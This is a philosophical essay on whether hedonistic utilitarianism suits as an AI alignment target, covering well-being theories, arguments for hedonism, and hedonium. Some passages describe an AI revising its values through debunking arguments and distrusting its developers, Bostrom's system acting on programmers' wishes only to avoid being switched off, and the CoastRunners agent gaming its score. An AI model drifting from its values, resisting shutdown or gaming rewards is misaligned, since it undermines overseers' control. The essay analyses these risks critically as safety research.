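# Hedonistic utilitarianism as a target for AI alignment, and the objection that flourishing includes more than pleasure

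## Pleasure, well-being and what an AI system might be aligned to

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right aim is the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, counting every sentient being's equally. Its classic defenders, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, had human conduct and laws in mind, but the view has since become a candidate goal for very capable AI systems. Suppose such a system could produce either of two futures. In one, an enormous number of minds exist in steady bliss, but none of them acts, makes decisions or interacts with another. In the other, people think, choose, quarrel and raise children together, with the boredom and grief that such lives involve, and the total of pleasure minus pain is lower. A hedonistic utilitarian must prefer the blissful future. Critics object that flourishing, or living well as a whole, includes more than pleasure, because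 it consists partly of acting for reasons and living with others.

Hedonistic utilitarianism combines several claims, only one of which is about pleasure. To assess the objection, one has to know which of them it applies to.

### Theories of well-being

That claim is a theory of well-being. Well-being is what is good for someone in itself, not just useful for getting something else. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something merely useful. Being good for someone also differs from being good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, but that leaves open whether it made the donor's own life better.

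Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of well-being into three families. According to hedonism, well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. If a woman plays water polo with friends, the friendship and the exercise are good for her only to the extent that they bring her enjoyment, then or later. A full hedonist also holds that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, but that it is good because it fulfils human nature, agrees with the hedonist about what is good but not about why.

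Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. A woman who wants to write a great novel is better off if she writes one, but not if she falsely believes she has. These theories owe much of their influence to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and could observe choices instead. One objection comes from Parfit, who imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for another dose every morning. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug would make a person better off, which is hard to believe. Desire theorists can reply that only desires about the shape of one's whole life matter, or only those a person would still have if fully informed. Even the second version faces John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed about her options, wants above all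 to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her, while others take the case as a reason to give up the theory.

Objective list theories hold that several things, usually including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On such a theory, a man's friendship with someone who is sick is good for him even in a month when it brings him mostly worry. The usual objection is that these lists are elitist, since they count things as benefiting people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some reply with a hybrid view, on which friendship benefits only those who take some pleasure in it or want it, while others reply that a theory can be elitist and still be true.

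Perfectionism is the view that the good is the development of a being's nature. If acquiring knowledge belongs to human nature, then learning astronomy makes a human life better, apart from any pleasure it brings. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who located the human good in exercising reason well. Philosophers dispute its place among the families of theories of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being treats it as an explanation of why the items on an objective list are good for people. The encyclopedia's *Consequentialism* entry instead describes it as the view that certain states make a person's life good without necessarily being good *for* that person. This difference affects which part of hedonistic utilitarianism the flourishing objection challenges.

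### The parts of hedonistic utilitarianism

A theory of well-being does not by itself determine what anyone should do. An egoist who cares only about his own pleasure can be a consistent hedonist. Hedonistic utilitarianism requires further claims, each of which has opponents. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and colleagues, defines these claims.

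| Part | What it claims | What an opponent might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Only the value of outcomes decides what one ought to do | Breaking a promise is wrong in itself, apart from its effects |
| Welfarism | Only well-being makes an outcome good or bad | Equality or natural beauty has value of its own |
| Hedonism | Well-being is pleasure minus pain | Knowledge and friendship are good for people beyond the pleasure they give |
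| Impartiality | A given amount of well-being has the same value whoever has it | One may favour one's family, or should favour the worst-off |
| Aggregation | The value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it | No number of mild headaches is as bad as one death |
| The total view | More total well-being is better, including well-being from additional lives | Creating extra happy people does not in itself improve the world |

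Together the claims about value yield a formula. Let vᵢ(t) stand for the valence of being i's experience at time t, that is, how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is, with pleasant experiences above zero and unpleasant ones below. The value of an outcome is then

V = Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢ(t)

which is the sum over all beings and all times. Valence is the only quantity in the formula, because nothing but well-being counts and well-being is pleasure minus pain. The terms carry no weights, because everyone counts equally. And the sum runs over whoever exists in the outcome, so an agent can raise V by making existing beings happier or by making more beings. Consequentialism then directs the agent to the action with the highest V. An agent unsure of the results can use expected value instead, multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up. A 10 per cent chance of saving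 1,000 lives (100 expected) then beats a 50 per cent chance of saving 150 (75 expected).

Suppose a person spends ten of her sixteen waking hours at a valence of +3, four at −2 and two at +6. Her day is worth 30 − 8 + 12 = 34. A mind in uninterrupted mild bliss, at +5 for the same sixteen hours, scores 80. A hundred people living days like hers total 3,400, and forty-three blissful minds total 3,440, so by the formula a world with the forty-three is better. What the hundred people were doing counts only through its effect on their valence. The limiting case is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources.

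The arithmetic assumes a common unit of pleasure across different minds, and philosophers still dispute how to establish one. It also adds up moments within a single life, which some find as hard to accept as adding across lives. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being describes a soul choosing between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as one likes. If the human life averages 2 units of pleasure an hour and the oyster's averages 0.001, the oyster's total exceeds the human's after 160,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some would choose a long enough oyster life. Mill avoided this problem by holding that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. But if every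 pleasure has an ordinary positive value, enough of the lesser pleasure always outweighs the greater, so Mill's claim does not fit the formula. Critics have also long questioned whether his view is still hedonism, since something other than pleasantness seems to make the higher pleasures better.

### Which part an objection attacks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism divides the classic theory even more finely, into eleven claims, and says that most pairs of them are logically independent, so refuting one does not necessarily refute the others.

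The objection that flourishing includes more than pleasure is most naturally read as a challenge to hedonism alone, that is, to the claim that v is the right quantity. A critic who objects only to this could replace v with a richer measure that also counts friendship and knowledge, go on summing and maximising, and remain a utilitarian. Perfectionists of the second description reject welfarism instead. On their view, developing one's capacities makes a life good without being good for the person who lives it, and a hedonist about well-being could in principle accept this.

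The worry that an AI system would replace human beings with something happier is separate from the objection that flourishing includes more than pleasure, although the two often arise together. It depends mostly on counting everyone's welfare impartially and adding it up. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in terms of preferences that, for a total utilitarian, it matters little in itself whether AI systems share human preferences, provided that they count morally and get what they want. The replacement worry is just as strong in this version, which does not rely on pleasure. An objective list theory of well-being does not remove it either. If artificial minds could have deeper friendships and greater knowledge than humans with fewer resources, the total would still favour them. Even a strict hedonist can resist replacement by rejecting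 the total view or by giving extra weight to beings who already exist. Someone who wants a future that is rich in activity and also includes humans therefore needs a separate argument for each.

### Alignment targets, and three questions about them

An alignment target is what developers intend an AI system to pursue or embody, such as a state of the world, someone's wishes, a set of principles or a way of acting. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define it as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, the quantity that training tries to increase. This definition suits engineers, but using it means assuming that a target must be something to optimise, which is one of the points in dispute.

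Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. A system might do what a person instructs, what she intends, what her behaviour shows she prefers, what she would want if she were rational and informed, what is in her interest, or what it morally ought to do. These can conflict. If a compulsive gambler asks for help placing a bet, helping her would fit her instructions and past behaviour but not serve her interest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which takes up Gabriel's list, reports an emerging consensus that preferences inferred from behaviour are not enough. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the target altogether, in favour of standards suited to a system's social role, such as that of a good assistant. Hedonistic utilitarianism is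 one account of what a system morally ought to do. Gabriel mentions it at the outset, describing AI designed, over the long run, to create the greatest happiness for the largest number of people or sentient creatures.

Discussions of such proposals tend to mix up three questions:

- What is good?
- What should an AI system aim at?
- What should its developers train it on?

Developers can choose an alignment target without a theory of the good, and many do. The online essay *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* calls instruction-following the de facto primary target of current work. A system that follows instructions needs no view about whether pleasure is the only good. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. It asks for care and practical wisdom, and says it is not assuming a fixed set of correct values.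 It hopes that Claude, like a decent human being, can act ethically without first resolving the hard questions of moral philosophy.

Training can also fail to produce the behaviour that designers want. Gabriel describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score. They wanted the agent to finish the race, but it went round in circles collecting points and never finished.

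Roff (2020) conflates the questions in *Expected Utilitarianism* when she argues that a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian. Both choose actions by their contribution to a long-run total, but the learner's total is of reward, not pleasure. The reward is a number that programmers attach to results, such as winning at chess, and it can increase without anyone feeling anything. A system can also increase its own reward without counting everyone's pleasure equally.

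Gabriel draws a more careful conclusion from the same similarity. He thinks it will probably be easier to align reinforcement learners with theories that tell agents to maximise something than with theories of rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would produce. If so, the available training methods could bias the choice of aim towards utilitarianism before anyone had argued for it. It seems less clear how strong this bias is now, because developers have since found ways to train on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Klingefjord and colleagues describe, a language model compares possible answers using a short list of principles, which can include prohibitions, and developers then train on the comparisons.

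A hedonist can recommend aims for an AI system that don't mention pleasure. Utilitarians distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which is how an agent should choose. *Types of Utilitarianism* borrows a comparison with golf from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. The laws of physics determine where the ball will land, but a good player takes her shot without solving equations. Nearly all utilitarians advise people to keep promises and tell the truth routinely, because constantly calculating consequences is slow and error-prone. Hedonists add that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, since they can't lose themselves in a book or a game while monitoring their enjoyment. So a hedonist might well advise an AI company to build a system that is honest and obeys the law, and to leave pleasure out of its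 instructions.

It is uncertain how stable that advice would be. Roff argues that the distinction between criterion and procedure tends to break down when pressed. This seems too quick for human beings, who really are bad at the calculation. But the standard reasons for indirectness depend on the limits of whoever is calculating, so they weaken as those limits recede. If a system could reliably forecast and produce the blissful future described at the start, those reasons would give a hedonist little ground for telling it to do anything else, unless she had begun to doubt hedonism itself.

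## The case for making pleasure the aim

The best arguments for hedonism start from how anyone could know what is good, and do not claim that the view fits ordinary moral opinion. Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024), agrees with critics that hedonism is counterintuitive. He and others who argue this way conclude that pleasure is the only good thing of any kind. This goes further than hedonism about well-being, because it also denies that equality and natural beauty are good in themselves.

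### Goodness as something felt

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette thinks that people are directly aware of goodness whenever they feel pleasure. She first defended this view in her dissertation, writing as Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*. A shorter version comes from Rawlette, in *Precis of The Feeling of Value*. By intrinsic goodness she means the goodness a thing has purely because of its own internal properties. In outline, her argument is this:

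1. All pleasant experiences share a felt quality, and the only accurate way to describe that quality is to call it good.
2. People get their concept of intrinsic goodness from feeling this quality, so to be intrinsically good is simply to have it.
3. Only experiences have felt qualities.
4. So pleasant experiences are intrinsically good, and nothing else is.
5. The felt quality contains no reference to who has it or who should act on it, so it gives a reason to anyone who can produce it.
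6. So everyone has reason to promote the greatest balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, whoever has it.

In support of premise 1, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. After describing the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that she can describe only as "good" and "bad". Medical evidence also suggests that the badness of pain is separate from the sensations of an injury, since patients on morphine or with certain brain lesions can feel those sensations without finding them bad. This badness is also hard to replace. The doctor Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people whose leprosy had left them unable to feel pain in their hands and feet. The patients carried on even when signals warned them that they were injuring themselves. When Brand's team tried signals that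 hurt, the patients switched the system off. Rawlette concludes that the mind represents harm through something that is itself bad. These cases are good evidence that painfulness is a felt quality that strongly affects behaviour. They are weaker evidence that this quality is badness in the moral sense, since a feeling that people were merely driven to end would have the same effects.

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no one can define goodness as pleasantness, because a person who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Rawlette answers that the question only seems open because "good" has several senses. A torturer's pleasure, for example, is bad overall because a disposition to enjoy cruelty does so much harm, but considered by itself it is as good as any other pleasure that feels the same. She thinks nobody can coherently say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically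 bad in every way. That seems right, but it supports only the claim that pleasure has some goodness. If "intrinsically good" meant "pleasant", anyone who called knowledge intrinsically good, whether or not it is pleasant, would be contradicting herself. Such a person may be wrong, but she does not seem to be contradicting herself.

The best reply to Rawlette is that the "goodness" of pleasure is under-defined. On a modest reading, "pleasure is good" means that, other things being equal, there is nothing wrong with pleasure and people often come to want it. Hardly anyone denies this. On an ambitious reading, it means that people should treat pleasure as something to maximise. More is always better than less, it is a mistake to be indifferent to any pleasure, and no state of mind without pleasure is worth having for itself. Hedonistic utilitarianism needs the ambitious reading. But that reading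 is a claim about how to act towards pleasure in every part of life, and attending to what a pleasure feels like does not seem enough to establish it. Suppose someone could earn millions of years of bliss through decades of hard work, but would rather have a short and easy life. She may feel pleasure exactly as a hedonist does and simply care less about having more of it.

Rawlette could answer by appealing to her dissertation, written under the name Hewitt, where she describes the felt quality as a degree of "ought-to-be-ness". That would build at least part of what the ambitious reading claims into the feeling itself. But she also says she does not expect introspection to settle whether pleasure gives reasons to everyone, because the theories people already hold may affect what they find. The same worry applies to whether they find an "ought" in the feeling at all.

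She has another argument for impartiality that does not rely on introspection. Following Derek Parfit, she holds that a person is nothing more than a series of connected experiences, so there is no enduring self whose pain could give reasons to that self alone. This is a serious challenge to egoists, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that pleasure is the only source of reasons. It implies that any reasons one person's pleasure gives apply to other people too, but it does not rule out other sources of reasons.

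### An argument from moral disagreement

Sinhababu reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that "good" means "pleasant". His argument depends on how unreliable moral beliefs are in general:

1. When people disagree about an objective moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error is widespread, one should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process.
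4. Introspection, or attending to what an experience is like, is reliable, and it shows that pleasure is good.
5. No other process is reliable in producing moral beliefs of its own.
6. So people should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and give up their other moral beliefs.

Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, measures a process's reliability by the share of its beliefs that are true. He uses historical examples to argue that moral thinking does badly. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Many societies have thought it right to exterminate their neighbours. Introspection has a much better record, at least on questions such as whether the experience of lemon yellow is bright.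 Sinhababu compares trusting introspection about pleasure to Galileo pointing a telescope at the sky after it had proved accurate on earth.

Introspection's good record on how bright or loud experiences are is a reason to trust it on how pleasant they are. Whether pleasantness is moral goodness is a separate question, and Sinhababu's best critics concentrate on it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, argues that direct awareness of pleasure does not help on either of the two main views of what goodness is. If goodness is something beyond pleasure, the hedonist still has to explain how anyone could know about it. If goodness is identical to pleasure, awareness of pleasure does not reveal that identity, just as people drank water for thousands of years without learning from the taste that it was H₂O. Sinhababu accepts the general point that someone can know one thing is present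 without knowing that it is identical to another.

He tries to close the gap with a theory of moral feelings. He says that calling an event good means that it should please every possible being with moral feelings. "Should" here means that their pleasure would be accurate, as a perception can be. Because different things please different beings, he looks for a kind of accuracy that could be the same for all of them, and settles on resemblance. A man who feels sad for a friend represents her feelings accurately if she is sad too. In the same way, delight is accurate about whatever shares its pleasant character, and only pleasure does. But it is doubtful that moral feelings work by resemblance. Fear of a flood, for example, seems to represent the flood as dangerous, although fear is nothing like danger.

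Introspection also produces disagreement. Some people attend carefully to their pleasures and do not conclude that pleasure is good in any sense that calls for promoting it. Sinhababu attributes such dissent to other, unreliable influences, as when someone with a strict upbringing feels guilty about sex and judges sexual pleasure bad. That explains some cases, but many philosophers who reject hedonism do not disapprove of pleasure.

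Even if Sinhababu's argument works, it gives people reason only to doubt that friendship or knowledge is good in itself, not to deny it. A system that replaced every friendship with bliss would be acting as if friendship were not good in itself. In the later argument, he says that pleasure is probably the only good thing, but having no reliable evidence for other goods is different from having evidence against them.

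### What evolution might discredit

Sinhababu also supports his case for general unreliability with an evolutionary debunking argument. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate this kind of argument with a woman who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she once took a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true, but she no longer has good grounds for it. Debunkers say that natural selection has had much the same effect on moral beliefs, by favouring those that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true.

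Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use the argument selectively. As Dale and Saad report, they argued in 2012 that evolution undercuts egoistic values but leaves impartial values of universal benevolence standing. One can set out the reasoning like this:

1. If natural selection explains why people hold a value, and selection does not track moral truth, then the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is correct.
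2. Selection readily explains why people put themselves first, and by similar reasoning why they favour their relatives and allies.
3. Selection does not explain equal concern for everyone's well-being, since helping distant strangers at one's own expense does little for one's descendants.
4. So impartial concern for well-being keeps its standing while its partial rivals lose theirs.

The conclusion is about whose well-being counts, not what well-being is, so someone could accept every step and go on to promote friendship and knowledge impartially. Hedonistic utilitarianism requires a further argument, like Sinhababu's or Rawlette's.

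Adding an evolutionary debunking argument exposes the case for hedonism to the strongest objection, which is that debunking also undermines beliefs its users want to keep. Animals that sought pleasure and avoided pain would usually have left more offspring, so selection would have favored the belief that pleasure is good. If a parent's partiality to her children is suspect because it helped her genes to spread, this belief looks suspect too. Sinhababu replies that the belief is a by-product. On his account, creatures had to know what they were experiencing in order to perceive their surroundings, so selection made introspection accurate, and accurate introspection happens to reveal that pleasure is good. That reply works only if introspection can detect goodness as well as pleasantness, which Carlsmith disputes. Evolution therefore gives hedonists no independent support. At best, it rules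 out some competing views if the case from introspection has already succeeded.

### An AI system that revises its own values

These arguments could persuade an AI system even if they are unsound. Suppose developers gave a system ordinary human values, and it then accepted Sinhababu's argument. It would set aside fairness and friendship as products of unreliable thinking, leaving pleasure as its only aim, even though nobody had chosen that aim.

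Dale and Saad examine this danger for debunking arguments in general, and find problems with the obvious precautions. Keeping the arguments out of a system's training data would mean removing premises that are scattered through ordinary writing about evolution and knowledge, which would damage the system's reasoning on other subjects. A capable system would probably find the arguments later anyway, and it might take the omission as a sign that its developers had something to hide.

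Training a system to respond only to good debunking arguments is no easier, because experts disagree about which ones are good. The system could also extend a debunking argument too far. Dale and Saad imagine one that learns to reject bias in favour of humans because the bias grew out of tribal loyalty. It might then stop valuing friends and family, since that concern has tribal roots as well. It could also apply the same reasoning to its own values, because humans shaped them and often influence one another in ways that have little to do with truth. A system that would prefer values that were easier to satisfy could look for arguments for adopting them.

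They give this advice because correctly revising its values in response to a debunking argument is never enough to make a dangerous system safe, while a wrong revision could make almost any powerful system dangerous. They therefore want systems that are slow to change their values and that overseers can correct. As one way to build this in, they suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In their example, developers train three copies of GPT-4, one as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist (who believes in duties that hold even when breaking them would do more good) and one as a believer in common-sense morality. The developers give all three fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has a discrediting evolutionary origin, then ask them to vote on killing a human, who is in fact fictional, in exchange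 for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

Dale and Saad accept that a body designed to hesitate is a poor choice where delay is dangerous, as in motorway driving. A convinced hedonist might add that the design protects discredited values. The best answer is that a civilisation can usually make up later for changing its values too slowly, but it may not survive changing them wrongly.

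### An appeal to what people already want

Rawlette and Sinhababu both rely on objective moral truth. Another argument for hedonium, which doesn't rely on it, is meant to show that people already want hedonium, whether or not they realise it. The argument starts by defining valence as how preferable a moment is. A person compares the moments of her life that she would like to relive, and numbers them so that she predictably prefers the higher-numbered ones.

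Most people who picture hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, do not want it. A defender of hedonistic utilitarianism attributes this to "value conflation", or mistaking a usual sign of value for value itself. For example, Jack wants as much money as possible and sees a large pile of one-dollar bills and a smaller pile of hundred-dollar bills. He is too far away to read the bills, so he chooses the larger pile. If he came from a society that had only one-dollar bills, he might struggle to see how a smaller pile could be worth more.

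The defender thinks people make the same mistake about variety. Five seconds on a beach followed by five at a waterfall seem better than ten seconds on the beach, even when every second has the same valence. He says this is only because people imagine a small thrill at the change of scene, although the stated valence already includes any such thrill. To avoid counting it twice, he suggests imagining that amnesia erases each second as it passes, so that nothing ever feels new.

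He then applies the correction to whole lives by comparing two of them. One is an ordinary middle-class American life, fairly happy and full of different experiences. The other is just as long but consists only of sitting in a chair and staring at a blank wall, at the highest possible valence throughout. He thinks that anyone who has stopped confusing variety with quality will prefer the second life. He also argues that it shouldn't matter whether the person in the chair is human, since people would care about a happier species descended from us. He concludes that a conscious machine can take the person's place, and that copies of it can fill the universe.

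The warning about double counting is fair for anyone comparing imaginary lives. But Jack is mistaken only because the story stipulates what he wants. Whether people ultimately want the greatest total valence is the question at issue, and someone who values variety for its own sake makes no error in choosing it. If a person still dislikes hedonium after all the corrections, the defender supposes that she has more conflations to uncover, so no preference could count as evidence against him. Besides the thrill of novelty, the amnesia removes memory, and with it most of what could connect one second to the next.

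The definition of valence causes a deeper problem. If valence means pleasantness, the claim that people would choose the blank wall is substantive, and many would not choose it, just as many refuse Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which offers perfect experiences cut off from the real world. If valence means preferability, the claim is close to trivial, since the moments with the highest valence are by definition those that people would most like to have again. Those moments need not be blissful; a woman might most want to relive the anxious night when she and her brother brought their father home from hospital. So the defender needs valence to mean preferability when arguing that everyone wants more of it, and pleasantness when concluding that the result would be bliss. Wanting to relive moments of one's own life also leaves open what one wants for an enormous number of other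 minds.

Ranking moments does not produce numbers that anyone can add, either. Suppose someone prefers a swim to a cup of tea, and a wedding to a swim. Each of these numberings fits her preferences equally well:

| Tea, swim, wedding | One tea and one wedding | Two swims |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 7 | 10 |

Which pair has the greater total depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. She could set the gaps between the numbers by saying how many swims she would give up for a wedding, but this method assumes that the value of several swims is the sum of their separate values, which the argument has yet to establish.

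### Whether value adds up over moments

The defender of hedonium does offer a derivation:

1. If someone prefers one scenario to another, she does so because of some difference between them.
2. A description of the conscious experiences in a scenario describes it completely.
3. So any difference that matters is a difference in experiences.
4. If the value of experiences depended on how they combined, something outside the experiences would have to account for it.
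5. So the value of a scenario is the sum of the valence of its experiences.

Premise 2 relies on a contested view in the philosophy of mind, on which reality has a complete description in physical terms and another in terms of consciousness, much as one can describe a cell through its biology or its chemistry. Even if that is true, step 4 fails. Let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be the experiences in a scenario, in order. The first three steps show at most that its value is some function of them, F(e₁, …, eₙ). The conclusion is that this function is the sum v(e₁) + … + v(eₙ), where v(e) is the valence of an experience. Many other functions use exactly the same information. One example is

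F = Σᵢ v(eᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ r(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where r is whatever value, positive or negative, comes from the relation between two experiences. Nothing outside the experiences enters the formula. Once the description is complete, it already settles which experience repeats another and which one contains a memory of another. A tune works in a similar way. The notes in order describe it completely, but its beauty is not the sum of the beauty of each note.

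Now compare two sequences in one woman's life, with the same total valence:

| Moment | A friendship | A repeated moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She talks to a stranger on a train: +2 | A warm bath: +3 |
| 2 | They quarrel over a loan: −2 | The same: +3 |
| 3 | They make up: +5 | The same: +3 |
| 4 | She sits with her friend in hospital: +1 | The same: +3 |
| 5 | Years later, they laugh about the loan: +9 | The same: +3 |
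| Total | 15 | 15 |

Someone who prefers the friendship can explain why by mentioning only experiences. The laughter at the end is about the quarrel, and the hours in hospital continue something that began on the train. She can accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion.

A hedonist may suspect that the content of the separate moments attracts her, because a reconciliation is not much like a bath. We can test this by shuffling the friendship so that the laughter comes first and the quarrel last. Each moment feels exactly as it did before, including any apparent memories, and the total is still 15. If she thinks the shuffled life has lost something, she values how the moments are related. The hedonist can answer that nobody living the shuffled life would notice, so nothing of value can be missing. That is a serious argument, but it assumes that only what someone feels at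 a given moment can matter, which the derivation was supposed to avoid assuming.

Rawlette is in a better position here, because she argues for something close to it. If goodness is a felt quality, a relation between two moments can be good in itself only if someone feels it, and then the valence of some moment already includes its goodness. She concludes that value is strictly additive, and that aiming at anything except the greatest total would arbitrarily ignore the goodness of some experiences. But the formula with r does not ignore the goodness of any experience, since it counts the valence of every moment in full and then counts something more. The case for adding up therefore depends on her claim that goodness is a feeling, which people who look for value within conscious experience do not have to accept. Joshua Shepherd, in his account of the value of consciousness, stresses the "complex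 overall shape" of valuable experiences as well as their valence.

Giving up additivity does not by itself rule out hedonium. If each of the ten pairs of moments in the friendship adds one unit for the connection between them, the friendship is worth 25, while five baths at +3 are still worth 15. But five baths that were twice as pleasant, at +6 each, would be worth 30, more than the friendship.

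## What maximising pleasure would produce

A very capable AI system could choose what kinds of mind to build, as well as choosing between given options such as a friendship and a series of warm baths. If it aimed to maximise total pleasure minus pain, it would compare every existing mind, including every human one, with whatever else the same matter and energy could support.

### Pleasure per unit of resources

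Suppose the system has a fixed stock of resources, R, and can build any mind that physics allows. A mind of type k costs cₖ and yields pₖ of pleasure, net of pain. If nothing but total pleasure counts, the system's task is to choose how many minds of each type to build, nₖ, so as to maximise

Σₖ nₖpₖ, while keeping Σₖ nₖcₖ no greater than R

The solution is to put all resources into the type with the highest p/c, the most pleasure per unit of resources. Moving resources from any other type to this one would raise the total. What a mind is like, whom it knows and what it does matter only if they change p or c.

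Here is an example with invented figures:

| Type of mind | Cost | Pleasure | Pleasure per unit of cost | Total from 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mind living alone | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 800 |
| A mind living in a community | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 600 |
| One pleasant moment on a loop | 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 5,000 |

The system builds only loops, even though a loop has the least pleasure and a member of the community has the most. Twenty loops need the same resources as one member of the community, and together they have 100 units of pleasure compared with her 12. If loops were impossible, the system would build solitary minds, because company makes each mind 50 per cent happier but doubles the resources it needs. It would build the community instead of solitary minds only if each member had more than 16 units of pleasure, and instead of loops only if each had more than 100.

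Hedonium, a word Shulman (2012) introduced for computing hardware in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, would have the highest ratio of pleasure to energy. Shulman points out that the Sun's output is many orders of magnitude greater than the energy that powers life on Earth, and that efficient hardware could run copies of animal nervous systems on far less energy than biology uses. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium, all human and animal life would contribute a negligible share of the total pleasure.

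Shulman calls hardware optimised for pain "dolorium", and expects it to produce about as much pain per unit of resources as hardware optimised for pleasure would produce pleasure. In animals, the worst pains may well outweigh the best pleasures, because a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success more than one mating increases it, but a designer of artificial minds need not copy that imbalance. A reader of his post pointed out that if a powerful group cares only about the balance of pleasure over pain, its rivals can extort resources from it by threatening to make dolorium.

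In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes how an AI system with a hedonistic goal might save computing resources. It would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps including memory, perception and language, and simulate little more than the brain's reward circuitry. It might also simulate that circuitry only coarsely, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their computational machinery.

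Other goals can lead to this kind of selection too. Bostrom says that similar problems arise for a programmer who wants to promote justice, freedom or self-development, and a system that maximised friendship would presumably settle on whatever was easiest to produce that qualified as friendship. *Utilitronium* (Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior) observes that no uniform arrangement of matter is best for complex values. A richer aim could therefore make the result more varied, though it still might not include humans.

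### "Make us happy"

*Superintelligence* also contains a cruder case, which shaped much of the early discussion of AI risk. In 2014, before large language models existed, Bostrom imagined programmers writing a final goal into a system's code. The philosopher John Danaher summarised the examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A system told to make people smile paralyses their faces in a permanent grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. A system told to "make us happy" implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres and keeps them in an endless loop of bliss.

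Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", when a system achieves its stated goal in a way that its programmers did not foresee and would not accept. The system may understand exactly what they meant, but its goal is to make people happy, so it has reason to do what they meant only when that helps with the goal, for example by keeping them from switching it off.

Critics such as Richard Loosemore objected that the story assumes one particular style of AI. The objection looks stronger now, because developers train language models on human writing, ratings of answers and written principles, and a model trained this way normally takes a request for happiness in its ordinary sense. Today the electrode example is more useful as a contrast with hedonium. The electrodes result from a misstated goal, so a system that followed the programmers' real wishes would not implant them. But a consistent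 hedonistic utilitarian does wish for hedonium, so a system that perfectly understood and followed her wishes would produce it. A system told to make *us* happy also has to keep us in existence, whereas one that maximises total pleasure can use our matter for something else.

People with the electrodes might not even enjoy the stimulation. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for more stimulation up to 1,920 times an hour and ignored their other needs. According to The Next Web (2021), later neuroscientists have suggested that the rats may have felt craving without pleasure.

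A system producing hedonium could make a similar mistake. Bostrom's system takes every shortcut that preserves pleasure as the system defines it. If that definition were wrong, the shortcuts could remove the feeling and leave only the machinery. Armstrong (2015) raises a related doubt in *Hedonium's semantic problem*. If descriptions of happy states were copied across the universe, their symbols might no longer refer to anything real, and the copies might then not be happy. A hedonist has especially strong reason to worry about this, because she would see no value in a universe of unfeeling machinery. But these are dangers in pursuing the aim, and she could hope to avoid them with better science. The objection from flourishing applies even if the system identifies and produces pleasure correctly.

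### When pleasure and happy lives come apart

One critic argues that maximising pleasure would probably not produce the far future that utilitarian writers usually imagine, which is full of happy lives. The people in it may be simulations, but they meet one another, learn things, make art and carry out plans. At present, only living beings feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more of it in the world has to improve lives or create new ones. Technology could change that. Evolution did not design human beings to produce pleasure efficiently, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most efficient source of pleasure resembled a human life.

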